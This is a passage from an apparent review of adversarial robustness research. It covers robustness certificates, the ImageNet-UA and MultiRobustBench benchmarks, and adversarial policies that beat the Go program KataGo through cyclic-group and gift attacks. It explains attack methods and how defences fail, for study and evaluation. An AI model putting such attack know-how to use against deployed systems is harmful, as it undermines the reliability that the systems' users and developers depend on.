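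The differences between defences are also hard to interpret. TRADES had the lowest recovery rate, but it had learned 98% of its canaries, compared with 67% for Mądry and colleagues' method, so the audit may partly measure how firmly each method memorises wrong labels. Attacking the same vulnerable pictures with their correct labels would be a more direct test. Still, the audit addresses an omission in robust accuracy, because two defences with the same score can differ in how badly they do on their worst pictures.

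### What a certificate proves

Even when a strong attack fails, a harmful change may still exist. A robustness certificate proves that, for one picture, no change within a specified set will alter the classifier's answer.

One way to get a certificate is interval bound propagation. The program feeds the network the whole permitted range for each colour value, instead of a single number, and works out, layer by layer, the range in which each result must lie. If the correct class must score between 3 and 5 and every other class between 1 and 2.5, no permitted change can cause a mistake. If the ranges overlap, the program can't certify the picture, although it may be safe, because the calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones.

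Another method, randomized smoothing, classifies thousands of copies of a picture with random noise added and takes a vote. No change with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of the vote, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $p$ is a cautious estimate of the winning class's share of the votes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Jung and Szyller used a $\sigma$ of 0.25, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. If $p$ is 0.9, $R$ is about 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 picture, that covers a change of about 80 brightness steps to a single colour value, or about 1.5 steps to all 3,072 of them. The guarantee is statistical, since the votes are a sample, and Jung and Szyller accepted a 0.1% chance of error.

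Certificates can nearly close the search gap. An attack gives an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower limit. Croce and Hein describe a model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 93.32%. It scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, so at most 64 of the 10,000 test digits remain in doubt. The model's designers had reported 96.38% using their own attack, which was consistent with the certificate, but AutoAttack showed that this figure was too high.

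This works much less well for harder pictures. Jung and Szyller trained a CIFAR-10 network with CROWN-IBP, a refinement of interval bound propagation, for the usual limit of 8 steps. It got only 35.9% of untouched pictures right, while the network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method got 49.4% right even under attack. A buyer would have to choose between a poor classifier with a guarantee and a better one with a test result that might be too high. Most would probably take the better classifier, which is a major reason attack-based scores still matter.

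The canary audit found no violated certificates, because every successful attack on a canary either needed a change larger than the certified one or hit a canary with no certified range. However, the certified ranges were much smaller for canaries than for ordinary pictures, averaging 0.06 against 0.45 under randomized smoothing. The proofs also depend on the software that produces them. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs, and Jung and Szyller cite work in which rounding errors let attackers break certified guarantees.

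Even a flawless certificate does not address the coverage gap, because it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same under a named set of changes. If the classifier already labels a truck as a frog, the certificate guarantees that it will keep that label under those changes. A certificate for 8 steps under $\ell_\infty$ covers $\ell_2$ changes only up to a size of about 0.03, while the usual $\ell_2$ test on CIFAR-10 allows 0.5. Tilting the truck by a few degrees takes the picture outside both limits. To certify the classifier against tilts, someone would have to identify them as a possible change and then produce a separate proof.

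## ImageNet-UA and attack types withheld from training

A certificate or an AutoAttack score covers only the kinds of change specified in advance, but attackers can use others. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. A fairer test of a defence would use attacks that its developers didn't train against.

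The paper has two different versions. The 2019 version scored a defence by comparing it with one trained on the attack used in the test. The 2023 version introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that averages accuracy over eight attacks that developers are not allowed to use in training.

### Comparing a defence with a specialist

The sizes of different kinds of attack aren't comparable. Suppose a classifier gets 50% of pictures right when an attacker changes their brightness and 20% right when the attacker warps them. The classifier may be bad at handling warps, or the warps may have been larger.

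The 2019 version got around this by asking how well a specialist would have done. In OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a post that summarises the method, the score is called Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR. Testers run attack $A$ at several sizes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ on the defence $m$, and divide its average accuracy by that of a defence $m_A$ trained on $A$ itself:

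$$\text{UAR}(A,m)=100\times\frac{\sum_k \text{acc}(A,\epsilon_k,m)}{\sum_k \text{acc}(A,\epsilon_k,m_A)}$$

If a defence gets 60%, 40% and 20% right at three attack sizes, and the specialist gets 80%, 70% and 50%, the UAR is 100 × 120/200, or 60. A score near 100 means the defence does about as well as one trained against that attack.

The choice of sizes still affects how strong an attack looks. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types on networks trained against those types. When they deliberately picked ranges of sizes that didn't match in strength, two of the attack types looked stronger than in the full results. They recommend starting at a size so small that training against it barely reduces accuracy, and going up to one that does serious damage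 or confuses people.

One of the five types was an elastic attack, which warps a picture by moving its pixels smoothly in different directions. Training a network against large warps generally made it better at handling them but worse at handling every other type of attack. This harm appeared across the whole range of sizes, so Kang and colleagues could rule out a badly chosen size as the explanation.

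OpenAI describes a similar conflict between the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Training against moderate $\ell_\infty$ changes made a network more robust to both kinds of attack. Training against larger ones lowered its accuracy under the $\ell_1$ attack but left its accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack about the same, so a developer who measured only $\ell_\infty$ accuracy would have missed the decline.

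Some of that loss may not be specific to $\ell_1$ attacks. Heavy adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images, and an image the network already misclassifies counts as an error under any attack. But this drop can't easily explain why one score fell while the other held steady.

### Training against several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried training against both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4 brightness steps. A network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ changes got 71.0% of pictures right under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ for each picture. A network trained on whichever attack did more damage to each picture got 61.1% against the same choice of attacks. They could have hoped for at most 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained only on $\ell_1$ changes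 and tested only on $\ell_1$ attacks.

This worked fairly well because the test used the same two attacks as the training. A small departure from them did more damage. Tramèr and Boneh trained another network on $\ell_\infty$ changes and on rotations of up to 30 degrees with small shifts, but not on mixtures of the two. It scored 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one or the other and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them, for example by rotating a picture up to 15 degrees and then changing its pixels by up to 2 steps. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, mixing lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

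Training on several attacks can also cause gradient-based tests to miss failures. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, and networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes learned to ignore brightness below a threshold. A tiny change to a black pixel then has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though a larger change would affect the output. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together also learned such a threshold. It looked robust to gradient-based $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 52%.

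### The rules of ImageNet-UA

ImageNet-UA has two rules for defenders. They may not use the test attacks to build their defence, and they must let the attacker compute gradients. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote 19 attacks for it, 18 of them new, and chose eight for the test because they were varied and worked on models of different sizes:

- Wood lays a pattern of concentric rings over the picture.
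- Snow adds snowflakes.
- Glitch greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bands and shifts the colour channels within each band.
- Gabor covers parts of the picture with a kind of textured noise.
- Kaleidoscope scatters coloured polygons over it.
- Pixel divides it into blocks and makes some of them look low-resolution.
- Elastic warps it.
- JPEG changes the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store a picture, which in turn changes the pixels.

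The score is called Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2. If $\mathbf{A}$ is the set of eight attacks and $\epsilon_A$ is the size allowed for attack $A$, the score of a classifier $f$ is

$$\text{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\text{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f)$$

Unlike UAR, this score is a plain mean of accuracies, with no comparison to a model trained against each attack, so an attack that is hard for every model lowers every model's score. Each attack comes in three sizes, and the main score uses the middle one.

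To check that the attacked pictures were still recognisable, Kaufmann and colleagues showed each one to four raters and took the majority vote. The raters identified 95.4% of the untouched pictures and 91.2% of the attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, and raters marked 16% of its pictures as too corrupted or ambiguous. A classifier's failures on Glitch are therefore slightly weaker evidence of poor robustness than its failures on the other seven attacks.

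The other 11 attacks are for tuning a defence's settings and for more thorough testing. Mintun and colleagues recommended roughly this split for corruptions, but they also wanted the two sets to be dissimilar, and some of these 11 attacks closely resemble attacks in the test. Polkadot scatters coloured circles, much as the test's Kaleidoscope scatters coloured polygons, and Whirlpool twists the picture, much as the test's Elastic warps it. Tuning on Polkadot or Whirlpool may well help with the similar test attack, just as training on speckle noise helped with the other noise types in ImageNet-C.

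### How an attacker optimises snow

An ordinary pixel attack changes the colour values directly. Each attack in ImageNet-UA instead has a set of hidden variables $\delta$ that control how the distortion looks, and a function that turns the original picture $x$ into a distorted one:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$$

The attacker runs projected gradient descent on $\delta$, so the limit applies to the hidden variables, and the pixels may change by much more than 8 steps.

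In the Snow attack, the program starts with a grid of numbers that are almost all zero, and a filter turns each non-zero number into a snowflake on the picture. Over 100 rounds, the attacker adjusts each flake's brightness to raise the classifier's error as much as possible. In the Wood attack, the rings come from the wave $\sin(\sqrt{x^2+y^2})$, where $x$ and $y$ are a pixel's coordinates. The hidden variables bend the rings by altering those coordinates before the program computes the wave.

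Optimised attacks lower accuracy far more than random versions of the same effects. On a sample of 1,000 pictures, an undefended ResNet-50 got 75.2% right when they were untouched and 74.8% with random snow. With optimised snow, it got 0.1% right in the main results. Random wood rings did more harm than random snow, lowering accuracy to 55.7%, and optimised rings lowered it to 6.3%.

Optimising the attacks also changes which defence does better. On unoptimised versions of the attacks, ResNet-50 averaged 59.1% accuracy with AugMix, which had done well on ImageNet-C, and 43.2% with adversarial training. Once the attacker could optimise, AugMix scored 3.5% and adversarial training 13.9%. The adversarially trained network also did worse on ImageNet-C than a plain ResNet-50. The choice of defence should therefore depend on whether the main concern is bad weather or a deliberate opponent.

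### What the scores show

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The $\ell_\infty$ row is for an ordinary projected gradient descent attack with a limit of 4 steps. The labels in brackets show which attack, if any, the developers trained against.

| Test | DINOv2 (none) | ViT-base ($\ell_\infty$, 4 steps) | ConvNeXt-base ($\ell_\infty$, 4 steps) | ConvNeXt-V2-large (none) | ResNet-50 ($\ell_2$) | ResNet-50 ($\ell_\infty$, 8 steps) | ResNet-50 (none) |
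|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 86.1 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 87.3 | 56.1 | 54.5 | 76.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 15.3 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 0.0 |
| UA2 | 27.7 | 25.8 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 39.1 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 34.4 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 6.3 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 | 12.9 | 21.4 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 0.4 |
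| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 | 30.2 | 4.0 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 0.1 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

All of these scores are low, given that people could still identify about nine in ten of the attacked pictures. Adversarial training gives some robustness to unseen attacks. It raised ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0% with $\ell_\infty$ changes and to 13.9% with $\ell_2$ changes, but lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by about 20 points.

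Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that $\ell_2$ training is the stronger baseline and that the usual focus on $\ell_\infty$ may be misleading. On these figures, the $\ell_2$ network's lead comes from a single attack, JPEG, where it scored 33 points higher. Without JPEG, its average would be 10.2%, against 10.4% for the $\ell_\infty$ network. It also isn't clear that $\ell_\infty$ training is generally bad for JPEG, since the two larger networks trained that way scored 39.0% and 52.6% on it.

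Other experiments partly support the conclusion. Kang and colleagues found in 2019 that $\ell_2$ training did slightly worse than $\ell_\infty$ training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but better against all the others they tried. On the equivalent benchmark for CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ training scored 45.8% and $\ell_\infty$ training 41.5%. But when the networks trained on about 1,000 times as many images, most of them computer-generated, the two methods were practically tied at 51.2% and 51.5%. So $\ell_2$ training is probably a sensible default for small training sets, but there is less reason to prefer it for large ones.

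ConvNeXt-V2-large had no adversarial training and classified no images correctly under the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack. Yet its UA2 was 19.2%, nearly twice that of the ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. Part of its advantage comes from being a larger and better classifier with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabeled pictures. A network can evidently become more robust to warps and rings without becoming more robust to small pixel changes.

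Networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks still generally did better on the new attacks than similar networks that weren't. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base in the table had a UA2 of 22.3%, compared with 9.7% for an undefended ConvNeXt of about the same size (89 million parameters). The $\ell_\infty$ score was a narrow measure, so the problem is mainly a coverage gap, and there is little sign here of a Goodhart effect.

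DINOv2, a large vision transformer with self-supervised pretraining, had the highest UA2, but its score may be too high because of a search gap. Under projected gradient descent, its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the perturbation limit rose from 2 steps to 8. Athalye and colleagues had listed such a flat result among their warning signs. Kaufmann and colleagues then ran two attacks from AutoAttack, which cut DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at every limit. The same attacks lowered the $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4 steps.

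That check covered only plain pixel changes, but all eight core attacks also use projected gradient descent. The JPEG result looks especially doubtful because the JPEG attack is the most similar to an ordinary pixel attack, and DINOv2 scored almost the same on both. If DINOv2's true JPEG accuracy were zero, its UA2 would be 25.9%, and its lead over the ViT-base would nearly disappear even if the other seven results were right.

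### Defences designed for unseen attacks

PixMix, a data augmentation method meant to make networks robust in general, blends training pictures with fractals and other complex patterns. On CIFAR-10, adding it to $\ell_\infty$ training with a 4-step limit raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 89.3% to 91.4%, which is unusual for a method that improves robustness. With an 8-step limit, UA2 rose by 6 points.

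PixMix scored only 15.0% without adversarial training, although on a smaller network, so the two methods seem to work well together. Part of the gain could come from similarity between the training and test images, since a picture blended with a fractal looks somewhat like one covered with rings or polygons. The gain on each attack would help test this explanation, but Kaufmann and colleagues report only averages for this experiment.

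Training on several norms also did well. Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to add during training so that the network withstands $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, reached a UA2 of 51.1% on CIFAR-10. The paper's main text compares this with 21.4% for the best defence trained on one norm, but its appendix lists another such defence at 39.8%, and the $\ell_2$-trained network mentioned above reached 45.8%. The real gain is therefore probably between 5 and 11 points, which is still useful. However, ordinary adversarial training with the much larger set of generated pictures did equally well.

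Perceptual adversarial training limits an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, rather than how much the pixel values change. The estimate, called LPIPS, compares the internal signals that the two pictures produce in a neural network. During training, the attacker may use any change that keeps the LPIPS distance small, including recolouring and slight warping, so nobody has to list the kinds of change.

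Perceptual training had done well in earlier tests on supposedly unseen attacks. But Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the LPIPS attack it trains on is stronger than the attacks in those tests and already includes a large part of them. ImageNet-UA is a harder test of whether the robustness carries over. On a version with 100 classes, perceptual training scored 26.2%, against 25.0% for the best network trained on a single norm. The paper's main text gives 22.6% for that baseline, which would make the gain 3.6 points instead of 1.2.

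### A bound on the loss under unseen attacks

Dai and colleagues wanted to know when robustness to one set of changes guarantees some robustness to a larger set. They call the changes used in training the source, $S$, and the changes available to the real attacker the target, $T$, which includes everything in $S$ and more. They split the network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final classifier $g$, which turns that list into an answer. The variation of $h$ is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

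$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the adversarial risks under the two sets of changes, then

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how much $g$ can magnify a difference in features, and $\rho$ limits how much the loss can magnify a difference in the output of $g$.

An unmodified picture of a truck is in $S$, so the highest loss among its versions in $S$ is at least the loss on the picture itself. Going from $S$ to $T$ therefore raises the highest loss by at most the difference in loss between the highest-loss version in $T$ and the unmodified picture. Both are in $T$, so the distance between their features is at most the largest such distance in $T$, and their losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that largest distance. Averaging over all pictures gives the bound.

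For example, if $\rho$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 2 and the variation is 0.1, an adversarial risk of 0.5 under the known attack can't exceed 0.7 under the unseen one. If the variation is 10, the bound allows a rise of 20, which is too large to be useful to the developer. The bound also applies only to a loss that changes gradually. Counting mistakes gives a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, so the bound doesn't directly limit the drop in accuracy.

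The larger difficulty is that $V(h,T)$ depends on the unseen attack, so a developer can measure only $V(h,S)$. Dai and colleagues bridge this by assuming that an expansion function $s$ exists, which limits the unknown variation in terms of the known one:

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

The function must also shrink to zero as the known variation does. Then a developer can make the unknown variation small by making the known one small.

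The assumption is easy to satisfy in simple cases, such as when $h$ is a weighted sum of pixel values. If training allows changes of 8 steps and the real attacker may use 16, doubling the limit at most doubles the variation, so $s(v)=2v$ works. The assumption may fail for deep networks, whose features might hardly move for any change of up to 8 steps and then change abruptly at 9, or stay steady under pixel noise but shift a great deal when the truck tilts. Nobody can check the assumption for an attack they haven't thought of, so the bound explains why a method might work but can't certify a network against unknown attacks.

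Variation regularisation puts this into practice by adding a penalty for $V(h,S)$ to the training loss. On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, adding it to perceptual training raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5%, a larger gain than perceptual training itself made over the single-norm baseline. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 75.0% to 69.4%, so whether the method is worth using depends on how often the classifier will be attacked.

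### Ranking by the average and by the worst attack

UA2 is a mean, and the scores of the models in the table vary widely across attacks. ConvNeXt-base has a UA2 of 22.3%, but scored 47.9% on Wood and 2.5% on Kaleidoscope. An opponent who has tried both will use Kaleidoscope. DINOv2 scored highest on Kaleidoscope and lowest on Snow, at 14.2%.

Ranking the seven models by their worst attack leaves the top three in the same order. ConvNeXt-V2-large falls from fourth to last, tied with the undefended ResNet-50, because neither model classified any image correctly under the JPEG attack. The UA2 scores alone don't show this drop. Even a model's lowest score across the eight attacks overstates its robustness, because a real attacker could choose a different attack for each image.

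Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, publish separate rankings for the average and the worst attack. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, for 180 attacks in all. As with UAR, each score compares the model with a specialist, in this case a small network trained on the attack in question. The two scores for a model $m$ are

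$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\frac{1}{180}\sum_{A}\frac{\text{acc}(A,m)}{\text{acc}(A,m_A)},\qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{A}\frac{\text{acc}(A,m)}{\text{acc}(A,m_A)}$$

The highest average score was 67.76, and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Since no specialist can be more than 100% accurate, the model that scored 3.30 got at most 3.3% of pictures right under its worst attack, less than the 10% expected from guessing at random among CIFAR-10's ten classes.

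The top three models in the worst case were all different from the top three on average. The leaders on average were two versions of Meta Noise Generation and a network trained on $\ell_2$ changes with a million extra synthetic pictures. In the worst case, perceptual training with variation regularisation came first, followed by perceptual training alone and a method that used no attacks in training. Those three ranked fourth to sixth on average. They also had the lowest accuracy on untouched pictures, about 72%, compared with 81% to 92% for the three leaders on average.

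The top three worst-case scores were 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47. All three models fail almost completely against at least one attack, so the differences between their scores give a buyer little reason to prefer one over another. Each score is also a minimum over 180 attacks, so a single attack can determine it. Dai and colleagues found that elastic warps and a related attack that shifts pixels were generally the hardest to withstand. The worst-case ranking may therefore mostly reflect how well models handle warps.

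Still, an opponent needs only one attack that works. When Dai and colleagues trained networks for longer with perceptual training, the average score generally rose but the worst-case score fell. Elastic attacks accounted for nearly all of this divergence, since the worst score on each of the other types improved. A developer who used the average to decide when to stop training would have picked a network that was easier to break. This is close to the strong form of Goodhart's law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, in which raising the measure does harm, although here the harm was limited to elastic attacks.

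Extra synthetic data raised the average to 69.14, higher than anything on the leaderboard, but made no clear difference to the worst case. Larger networks generally did worse on both scores in these experiments, and Dai and colleagues suspect that the larger ones overfit to the attacks used in training. On ImageNet-UA, larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks did better, with UA2 rising from 9.8% at 29 million parameters to 19.1% at 198 million. Those networks had no adversarial training, so they had no attacks to overfit to, which may explain the difference.

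More recently, *Auto-ART* also reports a large gap between average and worst-case scores, 23.5 percentage points on leading models when tests cover several norms and other kinds of change. This gap is much smaller than the one in MultiRobustBench, but the two tests use different attacks and scales, so the difference isn't evidence that defences have improved.

### How unseen the attacks still are

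The attacks in ImageNet-UA and the code that generates them are public. This lets researchers reproduce results and check the attacks for mistakes, but it also means that the ban on training with them relies on trust. A developer could train on Snow and Wood or, less blatantly, try 20 versions of a defence and publish the one with the highest UA2. Using the test attacks to choose between versions would also break the rule, and it would be very hard to detect.

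MultiRobustBench reports the share of its 180 attacks that each defence saw in training. This was 8.84% for the defence with the best average score and 11.60% for the one with the best worst-case score. The test is looser than ImageNet-UA because known and unknown attacks go into the same score, but readers can at least see how much of it was new to each model. The share doesn't account for similarity between attacks, so a defence trained on one kind of warp would count as never having seen another.

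Some researchers now update a defence as new attacks appear, rather than expecting it to withstand every attack from the start. *Auto-ART* describes a 2025 method for this, continual robust training, which also tries to preserve robustness to earlier attacks. Its developers tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks, all drawn from a fixed list. The method does not guarantee robustness to attack types left out of training, so an attacker who invents a new type will have an advantage until the developers discover it and retrain the defence.

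## Go programs trained against known attacks

Go gives an attacker far fewer options than image classification does. Two players take turns on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and an attacker can legally only place a stone or pass. A threat model can therefore include every legal move, which leaves no coverage gap. Go programs also play far better than people do. If robustness is achievable anywhere, it should be achievable in Go. Yet researchers have repeatedly used little compute to find ways to beat one of the strongest programs, even after its developer trained it against their earlier attacks.

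### How KataGo learns

The program is KataGo, which is open-source. Its creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that a neural network takes in a board position and produces a list of plausible next moves and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches by trying out the suggested moves and the likely replies, and running the network on the positions that result. Search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the tree of possibilities. Recent versions need only about 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

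The network plays better with search than alone, and KataGo learns from this difference. It plays huge numbers of games against itself using search, and the network trains to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game. A better network improves the search, which produces better games for further training.

Any weakness that is easy to find should soon lose games in self-play, because every opponent is trying to win. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit. In practice, however, KataGo trains only against itself, and it won't learn to punish a mistake that neither side detects.

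### An adversary that is bad at Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started by playing at random, so it first faced early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved up to stronger ones as it won.

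The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without search, would pass while it was still behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing and trained another adversary against the patched program.

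The new adversary found a weakness that was much harder to fix. In Go, connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group and KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones, or cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring at almost any point by capturing the stones inside it, but it treats the ring as safe until the adversary is one move from capturing it.

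This cyclic attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it far stronger than humans, and 72% when it used 10 million. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to people, because one that won by playing better Go would only have shown that KataGo could be stronger.

Human experts also learned the strategy by studying the games, and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

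### Three ways to say that a Go program is robust

Robust accuracy doesn't carry over to Go, because the result depends on how much the attacker has trained and how much the defender searches. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness instead.

A program is human-robust if a reasonably skilled person could not take over at any point in a game and reliably get a much better result. This standard is demanding but fair for a program that is supposed to be superhuman. None of the defended programs tested met it, since an amateur can beat a cyclic attack by capturing the inside group.

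Training-compute robustness is the least compute that an attacker needs. For a program $\pi$ and a set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible ways to train an adversary, it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\big\{\text{compute}(t):\Pr(\pi_t\text{ beats }\pi)\geq 1-p\big\}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the adversary that method $t$ produces, and it may use no more compute per move than $\pi$ does. Nobody can try every method, so each successful attack only gives an upper limit. There is always a trivial limit at $p=0.5$. Spending as much as KataGo's developers did would produce another KataGo, which would win half its games against the original.

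Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how fast the program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program needs much more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, searching harder is a poor remedy for the flaw.

### Training on hand-written positions

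Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022. He started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new versions of the attack. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. Wu had solved the problem by the usual standard of a robustness test, which uses the same attack before and after the defence.

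Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned existing adversaries on games against the retrained KataGo. They report that the original adversary went from winning no games to winning 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. The new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one.

Another attack, the gift attack, works differently. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, which only makes sense if KataGo can capture one in return. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo therefore loses a turn, which the adversary uses to bring a dead group back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

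In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic adversary to the training games. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned another cyclic adversary, which favoured a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

KataGo's loss rate against the original adversary fell from 97% to zero, but its loss rate against the best adversary available at each date fell only from 97% to 75%, so most of the apparent gain was specific to the stored attack. The 75% figure probably understates how often KataGo can be beaten, because the adversary was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped its training to save money.

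### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo may have seen too few attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training the defender and the adversary, each against the latest version of the other. They started from a 2022 version of KataGo and completed nine rounds of defence. In each round, 18% of the defender's games were against the adversary, a far larger share than Wu had used, and the rest were self-play.

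Each defender quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and the final defender also beat all the earlier adversaries. Although still clearly superhuman, the final defender was somewhat weaker in ordinary play than the version of KataGo it had started from, which was also clearly superhuman and won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested the final defender in two ways. They first used a ninth adversary, the next in the sequence, which no defender had trained against. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. They also trained a new adversary that had never played the eight earlier defenders. It started from a checkpoint saved early in the original adversary's training, before that program had discovered the cyclic attack, and still found a cyclic attack of its own. It gets the defender to link the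 ring with a normally reliable shape called a bamboo joint, then threatens to cut the joint. The defender protects the joint and loses the ring on the next move.

This new adversary, with less than 5% of the defender's total compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. A second adversary, trained from the finished version of the original, won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts.

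### Stored and freshly trained adversaries

A stored adversary is a static attack set. It plays a strategy that worked against an older program, so beating it shows only that the defender has learned to counter that strategy. A freshly trained adversary is an adaptive attack, because it plays many thousands of games against the defended program before the test and can find flaws that the defence missed or introduced. This attack is realistic, since anyone can download KataGo and train an adversary against it.

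The table gives the win rates of the main adversaries at different amounts of search by the defender. Compute is the amount used to train the adversary and any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the amount used to train the defender.

| Defender | Adversary | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
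| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the sequence | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, from early checkpoint | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, from original adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

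A win rate on its own is nearly useless here, because the fresh adversary can win 81% or 4% of games against the same program, depending on how much that program searches. Tseng and colleagues' introduction gives the headline figure of 92% without saying how much KataGo was searching.

The defences helped somewhat. Two of the three new adversaries stopped working against the nine-round defender once it searched a few thousand positions per move, whereas the original attack on the undefended KataGo still won most games at 10 million visits. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so extra search did not remove the weakness.

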